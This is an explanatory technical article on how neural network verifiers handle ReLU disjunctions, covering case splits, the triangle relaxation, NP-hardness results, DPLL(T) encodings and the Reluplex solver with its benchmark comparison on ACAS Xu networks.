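# Handling disjunctions directly in neural network verification versus splitting them into cases

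## What does a neural network verifier decide, and where do the disjunctions come from?

Neural network verification means proving mathematically that a trained network behaves as required on every input in some range. It belongs to formal methods, the part of computer science concerned with proving programs correct. Nobody can define mathematically what it means to recognise a cat, so verification researchers prove narrower statements about a network, called properties. Albarghouthi (2021), in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, writes that the most studied property is robustness, which means that a small change to the input, such as a few altered pixels, should not change the network's answer.

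Other properties concern safety. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) checks such properties on a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The prototype consists of 45 networks, each of which takes five measurements, including the distance to the other aircraft and the speeds of both, and scores five possible manoeuvres. One property requires the network to advise "strong right" whenever an intruder is near and approaching from the left. Engineers had already tested an earlier version of the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but the inputs are continuous, so no finite number of tests can cover them all.

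### The counterexample query

A neural network verifier searches for an allowed input that makes the network violate a property. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual formal statement of the problem. Given a network N, a condition on its inputs and a condition on its outputs, the verifier decides whether some input x and output y satisfy both conditions and N(x) = y. To check a property, the user writes the negation of the required behaviour as the output condition. If the query is satisfiable (SAT), some allowed input breaks the property, and if it is unsatisfiable (UNSAT), the property holds.

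Anyone can check a SAT answer by running the counterexample through the network, but an UNSAT answer covers infinitely many inputs and needs a proof. Given enough time and exact arithmetic, a complete verifier always reaches one of these answers. Most tools use floating-point numbers for speed, however, and Isac and colleagues warn that rounding errors can then undermine the guarantee.

Katz and colleagues illustrate their method on a network small enough to solve by hand. It has one input x and two hidden nodes, which receive x and −x. Each hidden node applies the ReLU function max(0, ·), which returns a positive number unchanged and turns a negative one into 0. The output z adds the two results:

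z = max(0, x) + max(0, −x) = |x|

By its printed equations, this network returns its input unchanged only for x ≥ 0. Katz and colleagues write that it always does so, but an input of −1 gives an output of 1. The error doesn't affect their example, which asks whether some x in [0, 1] produces an output in [0.5, 1]. The answer is SAT, with x = 0.5 as a witness. If they had asked for an output of at least 1.5, the answer would have been UNSAT.

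### Two sources of "or"

Without the ReLUs, these queries would usually be linear programs (LPs), which can be solved in polynomial time. The weighted sums in a network are linear equations, the conditions on inputs and outputs are usually linear inequalities, and a problem whose constraints are all linear and joined by "and" is an LP. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) cites the result that if the only activation is the identity, the network computes an affine map and each verification question is an LP.

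A ReLU breaks this. The equation y = max(0, x) means

(x ≥ 0 and y = x) or (x ≤ 0 and y = 0).

This is a disjunction, a constraint that holds when at least one of its parts holds. The first part describes the ReLU's active phase and the second its inactive phase. *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2021) uses this form. Both parts hold at x = 0, which is harmless because both give y = 0 there. *Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026) makes one inequality strict, so that exactly one part holds at any point.

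No LP in x and y alone can express the same thing. The solutions of an LP form a convex set, so the midpoint of any two solutions is also a solution. The points (−1, 0) and (1, 1) both lie on the graph of the ReLU, but their midpoint (0, 0.5) does not.

Other activations also introduce disjunctions. The maximum of several numbers equals the first, or the second, and so on, which is how Bollig writes it. The sign function has one value for negative inputs and another for positive ones. Smooth activations such as the sigmoid cannot be divided into finitely many linear cases.

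The second source of disjunctions is the property. With three classes, a robustness property requires the right class to score higher than both the second and the third, so its negation is that the second or the third scores at least as high as the right one. One of the ACAS Xu properties contains an "or" even before it is negated, because it requires the advice to be either "clear of conflict" or "weak left" under certain conditions.

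### Case splits and linear programs

The obvious way to remove a disjunction is a case split, which replaces the problem with two subproblems, one for each side. Once every ReLU has a fixed phase, only linear constraints remain, and an LP solver can decide whether they are satisfiable. The |x| network has two ReLUs and so four combinations of phases. The results for the query with x in [0, 1] and z in [0.5, 1] are as follows.

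| First ReLU | Second ReLU | Consequence | Feasible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| active | active | x = 0, so z = 0 | no |
| active | inactive | z = x | yes, for x from 0.5 to 1 |
| inactive | active | x = 0, so z = 0 | no |
| inactive | inactive | x = 0, so z = 0 | no |

Each ReLU is either active or inactive, so a network with n ReLUs has 2ⁿ combinations. An ACAS Xu network has 300 ReLUs, so about 2 × 10⁹⁰ combinations, which is too many for any verifier to check one by one.

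A better procedure postpones the splits. In its usual form, as Isac and colleagues describe it, the verifier first drops the disjunctions and solves the remaining LP. If that LP has no solution, neither does the full query, so the answer is UNSAT. If the LP solver returns a solution that satisfies every ReLU constraint, the answer is SAT. Otherwise the verifier picks one ReLU, splits on it and repeats the procedure on both subproblems. These splits form a search tree, and the query is UNSAT when every leaf is UNSAT.

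In the encoding that Isac and colleagues use, a split only tightens bounds on variables that the LP already contains, so it adds no new equations. Each ReLU has an input b, an output f, and an extra variable a = f − b, which can never be negative. The active phase sets the bounds b ≥ 0 and a ≤ 0, and the inactive phase sets b ≤ 0 and f ≤ 0.

On the |x| network, the first LP might return x = 0 with a first ReLU output of 0.5. The linear constraints allow this, but the ReLU does not, since max(0, 0) = 0. So the verifier splits on the first ReLU. On the active side, the LP solver can return x = 0.5, which satisfies everything and ends the search. If the verifier starts with the inactive side instead, x must be 0, but the LP can still give the second ReLU an incorrect output of 0.5, and ruling this out takes another split. The search order therefore affects the amount of work even with two ReLUs.

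### When bounds settle the phase

Often no split is necessary. If x lies in [0, 1], the input of the first ReLU lies in [0, 1] and that of the second lies in [−1, 0], so the first is always active and the second is always inactive. The network then reduces to z = x, and solving a single LP is enough to answer the query.

Katz and colleagues declare a ReLU active only when a lower bound on its input or output is strictly positive, and inactive only when the upper bound on its input is strictly negative. In the example, 0 is an endpoint of the input range, so the input bounds alone would leave both phases open under this rule. In a worked example, Isac and colleagues conclude that a ReLU is inactive from an upper bound of exactly 0. This is safe because both phases give the same output when the input is 0.

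Bounds on later variables can also determine the phases of earlier ReLUs. Once the second ReLU is known to output 0, the requirement z ≥ 0.5 forces the first to output at least 0.5, and a ReLU with a positive output must be active. Verifiers make such deductions throughout the search, since every split tightens some bounds and may determine the phases of other ReLUs without further splits.

If the input range grows to [−1, 3], however, the first ReLU's input can be anywhere from −1 to 3 and the second's anywhere from −3 to 1, so the bounds don't determine the phase of either ReLU.

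### The triangle relaxation

A verifier can still say something useful about such a ReLU without splitting on it. It can replace the disjunction by a relaxation, a simpler set of constraints that admits every true solution and possibly some false ones. Suppose x lies in [l, u], with l below 0 and u above 0. The standard relaxation for y = max(0, x) consists of three inequalities:

y ≥ 0, y ≥ x, y ≤ u(x − l)/(u − l).

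The first two constraints keep y on or above the ReLU's graph, and the third keeps it on or below the straight line joining the graph's ends, (l, 0) and (u, u). Together they enclose a triangle, the smallest convex region containing the graph. All three are linear and joined by "and", so they fit into an LP.

For the range [−1, 3], the third inequality becomes y ≤ 3(x + 1)/4. At x = 0 it allows y = 0.75, although the ReLU returns 0. The error is largest at x = 0, where it equals −lu/(u − l) for bounds l and u. This error approaches 0 as either bound does, so tighter bounds improve the relaxation even when they don't fix the phase.

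In the |x| network, the second ReLU receives −x, with bounds −3 and 1, and its upper line is (3 − x)/4. Adding the two upper lines gives z ≤ 1.5 + 0.5x, which is at most 3 on the whole input range, so the relaxation proves without splitting that the output never reaches 3.5. The relaxation is still loose, since at x = 0 it allows an output of 1.5 where the true value is 0. If an LP with relaxed ReLUs has no solution, the query is UNSAT. Any solution it does have may not match what the network computes, so its input must be run through the network to check whether it satisfies the query.

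When the relaxation is too loose, the verifier must compute better bounds or split. One split is enough for this network. When the first ReLU is active, x lies in [0, 3], so the second ReLU's input is at most 0 and the second ReLU is inactive. When the first ReLU is inactive, x lies in [−1, 0] and the second ReLU is active. Most practical verifiers combine the techniques in this way, using bounds and relaxations to settle as much as possible between splits.

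### Why the worst case remains

Katz and colleagues also gave a proof that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete, even when the property contains no "or" of its own. A problem is in NP if every "yes" answer has a short certificate that a computer can check in polynomial time, and it is NP-complete if it is also at least as hard as every other problem in NP. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, found gaps in both halves of the proof and repaired them, so the result stands.

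To show membership in NP, Katz and colleagues used the violating input as the certificate, but they did not show that its coordinates can always be written in few enough digits. Sälzer and Lange instead used a certificate that lists one phase for each ReLU, which can be checked by solving one LP. Verification therefore takes polynomial time when the number of ReLUs has a fixed limit.

For hardness, the proof translates 3SAT into a network. 3SAT asks whether some assignment of true and false satisfies a list of clauses, each an "or" of three variables or their negations. With 1 for true and 0 for false, the expression 1 − max(0, 1 − x₁ − x₂ − x₃) equals 1 if at least one of the three inputs is 1, and 0 if none is. A single ReLU can therefore express a whole clause. The remaining difficulty is that network inputs are real numbers, so something must force them to be 0 or 1. The part that Katz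 and colleagues built for this purpose let every value between 0 and 1 through. Sälzer and Lange replaced it with

max(0, ½ − x) + max(0, x − ½) − ½,

which is 0 only at x = 0 and x = 1. Apart from the constant ½ at the end, this is the |x| network moved half a unit to the right.

Restricting the shape of the network does not make verification much easier. Sälzer and Lange showed that the problem is NP-hard even with one hidden layer and one output. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) proves that it stays NP-complete when no layer has more than four nodes.

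Exact verification remains hard in the worst case even without finely tuned weights, under the standard assumption that randomised algorithms cannot solve all NP problems efficiently. *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) proves that, under this assumption, no exact verifier runs in polynomial expected time for every starting network when small random noise is added to every weight and bias. The theorem concerns the worst starting network an adversary could choose, and Soltanalian does not claim that trained networks are usually hard to verify.

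If P ≠ NP, NP-completeness rules out a polynomial-time verifier, but it does not establish how much time is necessary. A network with d inputs, ℓ layers and at most n neurons in each hidden layer divides its input space into O(n^((ℓ−1)d)) regions on which it is linear, and a verifier can check them all. In *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025) proved that this brute-force method is essentially optimal under the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that 3SAT needs exponential time. If the conjecture is true, no treatment of disjunctions removes the exponential worst case. A better treatment can only reduce the number of cases on the networks that people want to verify, and whether it does so has to be measured.

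### Three meanings of "direct"

Handling a disjunction directly means keeping it as one constraint that the verifier reasons about, and splitting it late or never. Researchers do this in three ways. The first is to build the ReLU into the solver as its own kind of constraint alongside the linear ones, as Katz and colleagues did, whereas a general-purpose SMT solver would leave the choice of phase to its Boolean search. The second is algebraic and describes both phases with one set of formulas. The triangle relaxation does this loosely, and exact versions need more than ordinary linear constraints. The third applies to an "or" in the property, which a verifier can treat jointly in one run instead of running separately for each alternative. These choices are independent, so a tool may describe its ReLUs algebraically and still run once for each alternative in the property.

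## Why is it slow to give each ReLU to a general-purpose solver as an “or”?

A general-purpose SMT solver accepts linear constraints joined in any way by "and", "or" and "not", so it can take a counterexample query with every ReLU written as a disjunction. Albarghouthi shows that the formula grows linearly with the number of nodes and edges in the network. He also notes that SMT solvers can combine theories, so one formula could describe a network together with the ordinary code around it, such as a program that prepares its text input. Deciding such a formula can still take very long because of how these solvers divide the work.

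Many SMT solvers follow a scheme called DPLL(T). DPLL (Davis-Putnam-Logemann-Loveland) is an algorithm for Boolean formulas, and T is a theory, here linear real arithmetic. A SAT engine based on DPLL handles the disjunctions and works only with true-or-false variables. A theory solver, usually the simplex algorithm, handles the numbers and accepts only linear constraints joined by "and".

### The clauses for one ReLU

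Let b be the input of a ReLU and f its output. Albarghouthi encodes the ReLU as two implications: if b > 0 then f = b, and if b ≤ 0 then f = 0. The SAT engine needs clauses, so each implication becomes an "or":

(b ≤ 0 or f = b) and (b > 0 or f = 0).

DPLL(T) then replaces each atom, meaning a single equation or inequality, by a Boolean variable. With p for b ≤ 0, q for f = b and r for f = 0, the ReLU becomes

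(p or q) and (not p or r).

Strictly speaking, an equation is a pair of inequalities, which doubles the number of clauses but changes nothing in what follows.

This Boolean version is weaker than the original. If it has no solution, the original has none either, but the converse fails. Albarghouthi's example is "x ≤ 0 and x ≥ 10", which no number satisfies. Its Boolean version is "p and q", which is satisfiable. The solver therefore has to check every Boolean solution against the arithmetic, and it does so in a loop:

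1. The SAT engine looks for a truth assignment that satisfies all the clauses. If there is none, the answer is UNSAT.
2. The solver translates the assignment back into linear constraints and passes them to simplex.
3. If simplex finds numbers that satisfy them all, the answer is SAT.
4. Otherwise the solver adds a clause that forbids the contradictory combination and returns to step 1.

### The |x| network in the loop

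The two ReLUs have inputs b₁ = x and b₂ = −x, and the output is z = f₁ + f₂. For the query with x in [0, 1] and z in [0.5, 1], the only feasible phase combination has the first ReLU active and the second inactive, which DPLL(T) has to find by trial. The equations and ranges contain no "or", so they hold throughout the search. Each ReLU adds its two clauses, with variables p₁, q₁, r₁ for the first and p₂, q₂, r₂ for the second.

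Suppose the SAT engine starts by making p₁ and p₂ true, so that both ReLUs are inactive. The clauses then force r₁ and r₂, which mean f₁ = 0 and f₂ = 0. Simplex starts with every variable at 0 and tries to repair any violated bounds. Here z must rise to 0.5, which requires f₁ or f₂ to rise because z = f₁ + f₂. Both are already at their upper bound of 0, so the constraints contradict each other. The solver uses the equation on which simplex got stuck to identify the atoms responsible, and adds the clause (not r₁ or not r₂).

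On the next pass the engine keeps p₁ true, and the rest follows without guessing. Since r₁ is true, the new clause makes r₂ false, which makes p₂ false and q₂ true. The second ReLU is now active, so b₂ > 0 and x must be negative, which contradicts x ≥ 0. The atom b₂ > 0 is enough for this contradiction, so the engine adds the clause p₂, and the second ReLU must be inactive in any solution.

The engine now derives from p₂ that r₂ is true, r₁ is false, p₁ is false and q₁ is true. Simplex solves the problem with the first ReLU active and the second inactive, and returns x = 0.5. The loop has made three checks, and it never tried making both ReLUs active because the clause p₂ had already excluded that combination.

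### What the Boolean formula leaves out

The SAT engine chooses phases using only the clauses, which capture little of how a ReLU behaves. A ReLU has two phases, but four assignments to p, q and r satisfy its two clauses. One combines b > 0 with f = b and f = 0, which is impossible. Another combines b ≤ 0 with the same two equations, which is possible only at b = 0. The formula doesn't encode that q and r describe two pieces of one function that meet at 0.

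The formula also omits the relations between neurons. If 20 ReLUs in one hidden layer all receive the same single input x, with different weights and offsets, each changes phase at most once as x increases, so at most 21 phase combinations occur. The Boolean variables allow 2²⁰, or 1,048,576.

The lack of a relaxation slows the solver even more. Simplex receives only the atoms that the SAT engine has chosen. Until the engine picks a ReLU's phase, neither f = b nor f = 0 is among them, so no constraint connects f to b and f can take any value. The triangle relaxation would confine b and f to a small region before any split.

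For the |x| network on the wider range [−1, 3], the triangle relaxation proved that the output never reaches 3.5. In the DPLL(T) loop, fixing the phase of only one ReLU doesn't rule out 3.5, because the other ReLU's output is still unconstrained and can bring the sum to that value. Simplex finds a contradiction only after the engine has chosen a phase for both ReLUs, so it must check each of the four combinations separately.

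The same argument applies to larger networks. Suppose a network has one hidden layer and its output is a weighted sum of all the ReLUs, with no weight equal to 0. A single undecided ReLU lets the output take any value, so a contradiction with the output condition must involve every ReLU, and the resulting clause excludes only one phase combination. To prove UNSAT, the solver must separately check every combination that some allowed input produces. In a deeper network, one undecided ReLU also leaves the next layer's inputs unbounded, so the solver cannot use bounds to settle the phases there.

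A user can fix part of this by adding f ≥ 0 and f ≥ b to the formula as unconditional constraints, since both hold in either phase. A user who knows bounds on b can also add the upper line of the triangle. But that line depends on the bounds, so a solver that treats it as fixed will not tighten it when a later decision narrows the range of b.

### Why 2ⁿ is a ceiling

A solver has at most 2ⁿ phase combinations to rule out in a network with n ReLUs, but this number doesn't determine the running time, because a single conflict can exclude many combinations at once. If a contradiction involves the phases of k ReLUs, the new clause removes a fraction 1/2ᵏ of all combinations, regardless of the network's size. The clause p₂ in the example removed half of them, and a conflict between three phases removes an eighth.

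How much the solver gains depends on the explanation the theory solver returns. In Albarghouthi's simplified loop, the new clause negates the whole assignment. If that assignment fixes every phase, the clause excludes only one combination. *Automated Verification of Neural Networks* (Leofante, Narodytska and colleagues, 2018) describes a more useful version, in which the explanation contains only some of the inconsistent constraints. It also describes how modern SAT engines trace a conflict back through the chain of implications to derive a further clause, then undo several decisions at once. The solver keeps these clauses and can reuse them in other parts of the search.

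This helps a lot for the 20 ReLUs with a common input. If two phases never occur together, simplex can report a conflict between just those two ReLUs, and there are only 190 pairs. With the shortest explanations, a few hundred checks can settle a query with more than a million Boolean combinations. The benefit is smaller in networks with more inputs and layers, because many more combinations actually occur and conflicts tend to involve more ReLUs.

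Katz and colleagues report that they and others have also seen the exponential behaviour in practice, and conclude that the plain disjunctive encoding is practical only for very small networks. They add that general-purpose solvers are also slow for a reason unrelated to disjunctions. These solvers usually calculate with exact fractions to avoid rounding errors, which is typically at least ten times slower than floating-point arithmetic. A large network can require millions of simplex steps, during which the numerators and denominators can become very long. The slowness of an SMT solver is therefore not by itself evidence of how much time case splits take. The same caution applies to the timing comparison in the next section.

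Boolean search works better when the network is Boolean. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) describes how Narodytska and colleagues verify binarised networks, whose weights and activations take only two values. They translate the whole problem into a Boolean formula and give it to a SAT solver, so the search has no separate arithmetic problem to check after each assignment.

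### Early attempts with existing solvers

Researchers tried general-purpose solvers on neural networks well before ReLU networks became the usual target. In *An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verification of Artificial Neural Networks*, Pulina and Tacchella (2010) used an existing solver, HySAT, which combines Boolean search with arithmetic constraints. Their network had three hidden neurons and predicted one coordinate of an industrial robot arm's position from its six joint angles.

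The neurons used the logistic function, a smooth S-shaped curve. Pulina and Tacchella covered the curve with boxes of width p and allowed the output for a given input to be anywhere inside the box. If HySAT found no violation, the real network was safe too. If it found one, their tool ran the input through the real network. If the violation did not occur there, the tool narrowed the boxes and tried again.

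The training positions lay between −0.35 and 0.35 metres, and the network's output was supposed to stay in that range. Pulina and Tacchella could prove only that it stayed between −0.575 and 0.575, which took 11 rounds and about 6 seconds. The tool found a genuine violation at ±0.55, so the network's output does leave the intended range, and the proven range was close to the tightest possible.

They then checked the easier range from −0.65 to 0.65 with boxes of three different widths.

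| Box width p | Boolean variables | Clauses | HySAT time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 599 | 2,501 | 0.13 seconds |
| 0.05 | 5,273 | 29,322 | 30.26 seconds |
| 0.005 | 50,774 | 443,400 | 96,116 seconds (about 27 hours) |

The network and the property stayed the same, and only the number of cases per neuron grew. With just three neurons, making the approximation a hundred times more precise increased the running time from a fraction of a second to more than a day. The experiment shows how quickly a Boolean search can slow down when the encoding adds many more alternatives, even if the coarsest version already contains enough information for the proof. It doesn't show how the time grows with the number of ReLUs, since a ReLU needs only two cases and no approximation.

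Later comparisons tested more solvers on the same kind of problem. Tacchella (2011), in *Checking Safety of Neural Networks with SMT Solvers*, reported that the encodings were hard for the best SMT solvers of the time and that this limited verification in practice. Pulina and Tacchella (2012) ran a more extensive evaluation and called verifying such networks an outstanding challenge for SMT solvers.

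Leofante and colleagues, including Pulina and Tacchella, wrote in 2018 that the early attempts had handled activation functions "in the order of tens" and that the encoding hardly scaled to the deep networks then in use. Katz and colleagues report that the specialised tools before their own handled networks of similar size, with a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 nodes.

*Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (2018), from the Reluplex team, argues that verification has much to gain if researchers stop treating SMT solvers as black boxes and build theory solvers specifically for neural networks.

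## How does Reluplex handle a ReLU directly, and how much faster was it?

Reluplex is a theory solver for ReLU networks that Katz and colleagues published in 2017. Ordinary simplex accepts only linear constraints joined by "and", so a general-purpose SMT solver must choose a ReLU's phase before it has any constraint linking the ReLU's input to its output. Reluplex extends simplex to accept the ReLU itself, so it can work on a network before any phase is chosen. It splits on a ReLU only after several attempts to satisfy it have failed.

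### A ReLU as one constraint

An SMT theory determines which symbols a formula may contain and what they mean. Linear real arithmetic has rational constants, addition, multiplication by a constant, and comparisons such as ≤ and ≥. Katz and colleagues add one symbol, the predicate ReLU(b, f), which is true exactly when f = max(0, b).

With this predicate, each ReLU is a single atom, like a linear inequality. If the negated property contains no "or" either, the counterexample query is a list of atoms joined by "and", so the SAT engine starts the search with no cases to split.

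Each hidden neuron has two variables, b and f. b appears in the equation that computes the neuron's input from the previous layer, and f appears in the equations of the next layer. No linear equation connects b to f, so the solver can change one without immediately changing the other. An ACAS Xu network has 300 ReLUs, so it has 600 of these variables.

### How simplex stores and changes values

Simplex keeps a current value for every variable, a lower and an upper bound for each, and a set of equations called the tableau. Every equation expresses one variable, called basic, as a weighted sum of non-basic variables. To build the first tableau, the solver introduces a new basic variable for each linear constraint. The |x| network, with ReLU inputs b₁ and b₂ and outputs f₁ and f₂, gives

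e₁ = b₁ − x

e₂ = b₂ + x

e₃ = z − f₁ − f₂.

The new variables e₁, e₂ and e₃ have lower and upper bounds of 0. When they satisfy these bounds, the equations reduce to b₁ = x, b₂ = −x and z = f₁ + f₂, which describe the network without its ReLUs.

The solver can directly change only non-basic variables. After each change, it recalculates the basic variables that depend on them. The equations therefore always hold, but a variable may temporarily lie outside its bounds.

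If a basic variable is out of bounds, the solver has to pivot. It picks a non-basic variable that is in the same equation and has slack, meaning room to move in the right direction without leaving its bounds. It then solves the equation for that variable and substitutes the result into the other equations. This swaps the two variables' roles, so the solver can move the out-of-bounds variable to a permitted value. If no non-basic variable in the equation has slack, the constraints contradict each other and the answer is UNSAT.

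### The rules for ReLUs

Reluplex applies the same tolerance to ReLUs. It lets a ReLU's input and output be temporarily inconsistent and repairs them later. In the rules below, α(v) is the current value of a variable v, and l(v) and u(v) are its lower and upper bounds. A ReLU with input b and output f is broken when α(f) ≠ max(0, α(b)).

| Rule | Condition | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Update_b | the ReLU is broken, b is non-basic and α(f) ≥ 0 | α(b) := α(f) |
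| Update_f | the ReLU is broken and f is non-basic | α(f) := max(0, α(b)) |
| PivotForRelu | b or f is basic | swap it with a non-basic variable from its equation |
| ReluSplit | l(b) < 0 and u(b) > 0 | create two subproblems, one with u(b) := 0 and one with l(b) := 0 |
| ReluSuccess | all variables are within bounds and no ReLU is broken | answer SAT |

If a ReLU's input b is −2 and its output f is 5, Update_b repairs the ReLU by raising b to 5, and Update_f repairs it by lowering f to 0. The ReLU is active after the first repair and inactive after the second, but neither repair commits the solver to a phase, because a later step can change the values again. PivotForRelu is necessary when b and f are both basic, since the solver can't change either directly.

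Repairing a ReLU often pushes other variables out of bounds. The solver corrects these with ordinary simplex steps before it returns to the ReLUs. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2019) gives a small example in which repairing one ReLU breaks linear constraints that the solver has to fix before it can continue.

### The |x| network without a split

Katz and colleagues demonstrate the rules on the |x| network, with x in [0, 1] and z in [0.5, 1]. The variables f₁ and f₂ can't be negative, and b₁ and b₂ start without bounds. Each row of the table gives the values after one step.

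| Step | x | b₁ | f₁ | b₂ | f₂ | z | Remaining problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | z is below 0.5 |
| 1. Raise z | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | e₃ = 0.5 |
| 2. Pivot e₃ with f₁, reset e₃ | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | first ReLU is broken |
| 3. Update_b on the first ReLU | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | e₁ = 0.5 |
| 4. Pivot e₁ with x, reset e₁ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | e₂ = 0.5 |
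| 5. Pivot e₂ with b₂, reset e₂ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | none |

In step 2, the pivot turns the third equation into f₁ = z − f₂ − e₃, so resetting e₃ to 0 raises f₁ to 0.5. All variables are now within their bounds, and ordinary simplex would stop here with a false solution in which the first ReLU receives 0 and returns 0.5. Reluplex instead raises b₁ to match f₁. The remaining steps carry this change back to x and then to the input of the second ReLU, which ends at −0.5 and so agrees with the output f₂ = 0. ReluSuccess applies, and the witness is x = 0.5.

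The solver never chose a phase, but the example doesn't show that Reluplex saves splits. With x in [0, 1], the bounds alone determine both phases, so one LP would answer the query.

The run also depended on which variables the solver picked. In step 2 it could have raised f₂ instead of f₁. Update_b would then raise b₂ to 0.5, which makes e₂ = b₂ + x too large. Since x is already at its lower bound, the solver can only fix this by lowering b₂, which breaks the second ReLU again. Both of that ReLU's variables are now basic. If PivotForRelu swaps b₂ with e₂, the solver returns to its state before Update_b and can repeat this loop forever. If PivotForRelu swaps f₂ with f₁ instead, Update_f lowers f₂ to 0, f₁ rises to 0.5, and the solver can continue as in step 3.

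### When Reluplex splits

To get out of such loops, Reluplex counts how often it has applied Update_b, Update_f or PivotForRelu to each ReLU. When the count for a ReLU reaches 5, it splits on that ReLU. In the loop above, the third use of Update_b brings the count to 5. On the inactive side of the split, f₂ must be 0, so f₁ has to supply the whole output and the solver can find the witness.

Katz and colleagues chose the threshold of 5 repairs by experiment. They reasoned that most ReLUs would settle after a few repairs, so only the rest would need a split. A higher threshold gives the solver more chances to avoid a split but can waste time on repairs that don't settle the ReLU.

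Reluplex splits ReLUs into cases using a technique called splitting on demand. In plain DPLL(T), the SAT engine has the clauses for every ReLU from the beginning. With splitting on demand, the theory solver passes a disjunction to the SAT engine only when a split is needed, and the engine then chooses a side and backtracks if that side fails. A ReLU's disjunction therefore enters the Boolean search late, and many never enter it. The Reluplex prototype includes a small SMT core to handle these splits.

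The threshold also ensures that the search ends. Simplex finishes after finitely many steps if it chooses its pivots by a suitable rule, the solver repairs each ReLU only a limited number of times before splitting on it, and no path through the search tree needs more than one split per ReLU. In the worst case, the solver still splits on all n ReLUs and examines 2ⁿ combinations. Applying ReluSplit to every ReLU at the start would force this and turn Reluplex into the plain case-by-case method.

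The split rule as printed in 2017, however, has a gap. It changes only the bounds on b, which doesn't make f follow the chosen phase. Suppose the query on the |x| network requires z ≥ 1.5 with x in [0, 1], so the correct answer is UNSAT. After both splits, the tableau still allows x = 0 and f₁ = 1.5, because no linear constraint connects f₁ to b₁. The solver can't derive a contradiction, and it has no splits left. To fix this, a split must also add f = b on the active side and f = 0 on the inactive side. The proof that Reluplex is complete, in the appendix of the same paper, assumes that each fully split problem enforces these equations. Isac and colleagues use an encoding that does enforce them.

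The gap can prevent the solver from reaching an answer, but it can't produce a wrong one. ReluSuccess checks every ReLU before the solver answers SAT, and any contradiction among the linear constraints is also a contradiction in the full query.

### Bounds and back-jumping

Reluplex also uses the tableau to tighten bounds. If a basic variable v equals the sum of cⱼxⱼ over the non-basic variables xⱼ, then v can't be smaller than

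Σ cⱼ·l(xⱼ) over the terms with cⱼ > 0, plus Σ cⱼ·u(xⱼ) over the terms with cⱼ < 0.

Swapping l and u gives an upper bound. These bounds don't depend on the current values, so they remain valid until the solver undoes a split they rely on. For example, the second equation of the |x| network can take the form b₂ = e₂ − x. If x lies in [0.1, 1], then b₂ lies in [−1, −0.1], so the second ReLU is inactive and the solver can replace it with f₂ = 0.

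Tightening bounds takes time, so ordinary simplex programs do it sparingly. Katz and colleagues found it worthwhile because once the bounds settle a ReLU, the solver never has to split on it. Their program tightens the bounds of one variable after every pivot and goes through the whole tableau once every few thousand pivots.

Bound tightening can also reveal that a variable's lower bound exceeds its upper bound. This contradiction ends the current branch of the search and can rule out other branches too. Suppose the solver has made eight nested splits and finds that the contradiction follows from the fifth. Splits 6, 7 and 8 did not contribute to it, so the solver undoes all three at once without trying their other sides. SAT solvers have long used this technique, called back-jumping.

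Bunel, Turkaslan and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, describe Reluplex as a form of branch and bound, a search that computes a bound for each subproblem and splits further wherever the bound proves nothing. In their account, the repairs are a heuristic for finding a counterexample. A successful repair sequence ends the search, but a failed one proves nothing. Proofs of UNSAT come from the linear constraints, which for an undecided ReLU whose input is at most u are

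f ≥ 0, f ≥ b, f ≤ u.

This relaxation is looser than the triangle. For an input b between −1 and 3, it allows outputs up to 3 at b = 0, where the triangle allows outputs up to 0.75 and the ReLU returns 0.

The difference matters for the |x| network with x in [−1, 3]. The triangle relaxation proves without a split that z never reaches 3.5. The looser constraints give only f₁ ≤ 3 and f₂ ≤ 1, so z could be as high as 4 and Reluplex has to split. One split is enough because it also settles the phase of the other ReLU. The DPLL(T) loop, which has no relaxation, had to check all four phase combinations for the same query.

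### The comparison with other solvers

Katz and colleagues compared their prototype with four SMT solvers (CVC4, Z3, Yices and MathSat) and with Gurobi, a commercial solver for linear and mixed-integer programs. They picked two ACAS Xu networks arbitrarily and wrote eight queries, each to test whether a particular output could reach a particular value. All eight queries were satisfiable. Every solver had four hours per query. The table gives the times in seconds, with a dash where the solver ran out of time.

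| Solver | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVC4 | – | – | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| Z3 | – | – | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| Yices | 1 | 37 | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| MathSat | 2,040 | 9,780 | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| Gurobi | 1 | 1 | 1 | – | – | – | – | – |
| Reluplex | 8 | 2 | 7 | 7 | 93 | 4 | 7 | 9 |

Reluplex solved all eight queries in a total of 137 seconds. No rival solved any of the last five within the 14,400-second limit, so Reluplex was at least 155 to 3,600 times faster on these, depending on the query. The speed-up varied too much across queries and solvers to give a single figure. On the second query, Reluplex was about 18 times faster than Yices and 4,890 times faster than MathSat, but Yices was faster on the first query and Gurobi was faster on all three that it solved.

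According to Katz and colleagues, Gurobi's logs show that it solved queries quickly whenever it didn't have to split cases and timed out whenever it did. This fits the view that case splits were the bottleneck, at least for Gurobi with the encoding it received.

The queries were a narrow test, however, because the comparison with other solvers included no proofs of UNSAT. A solver can answer a satisfiable query as soon as it finds one suitable input, and the repair steps in Reluplex are well suited to finding one. To prove UNSAT, a solver has to rule out every branch of the search. *Proving that safety-critical neural networks do what they're supposed to* (2017), a blog post by a collaborator at Intel Labs, which sponsored the work, argues that fast methods for finding adversarial inputs already existed, so the real purpose of an SMT solver in checking robustness is to prove that there are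 none.

### How much of the speed-up comes from the ReLU rules?

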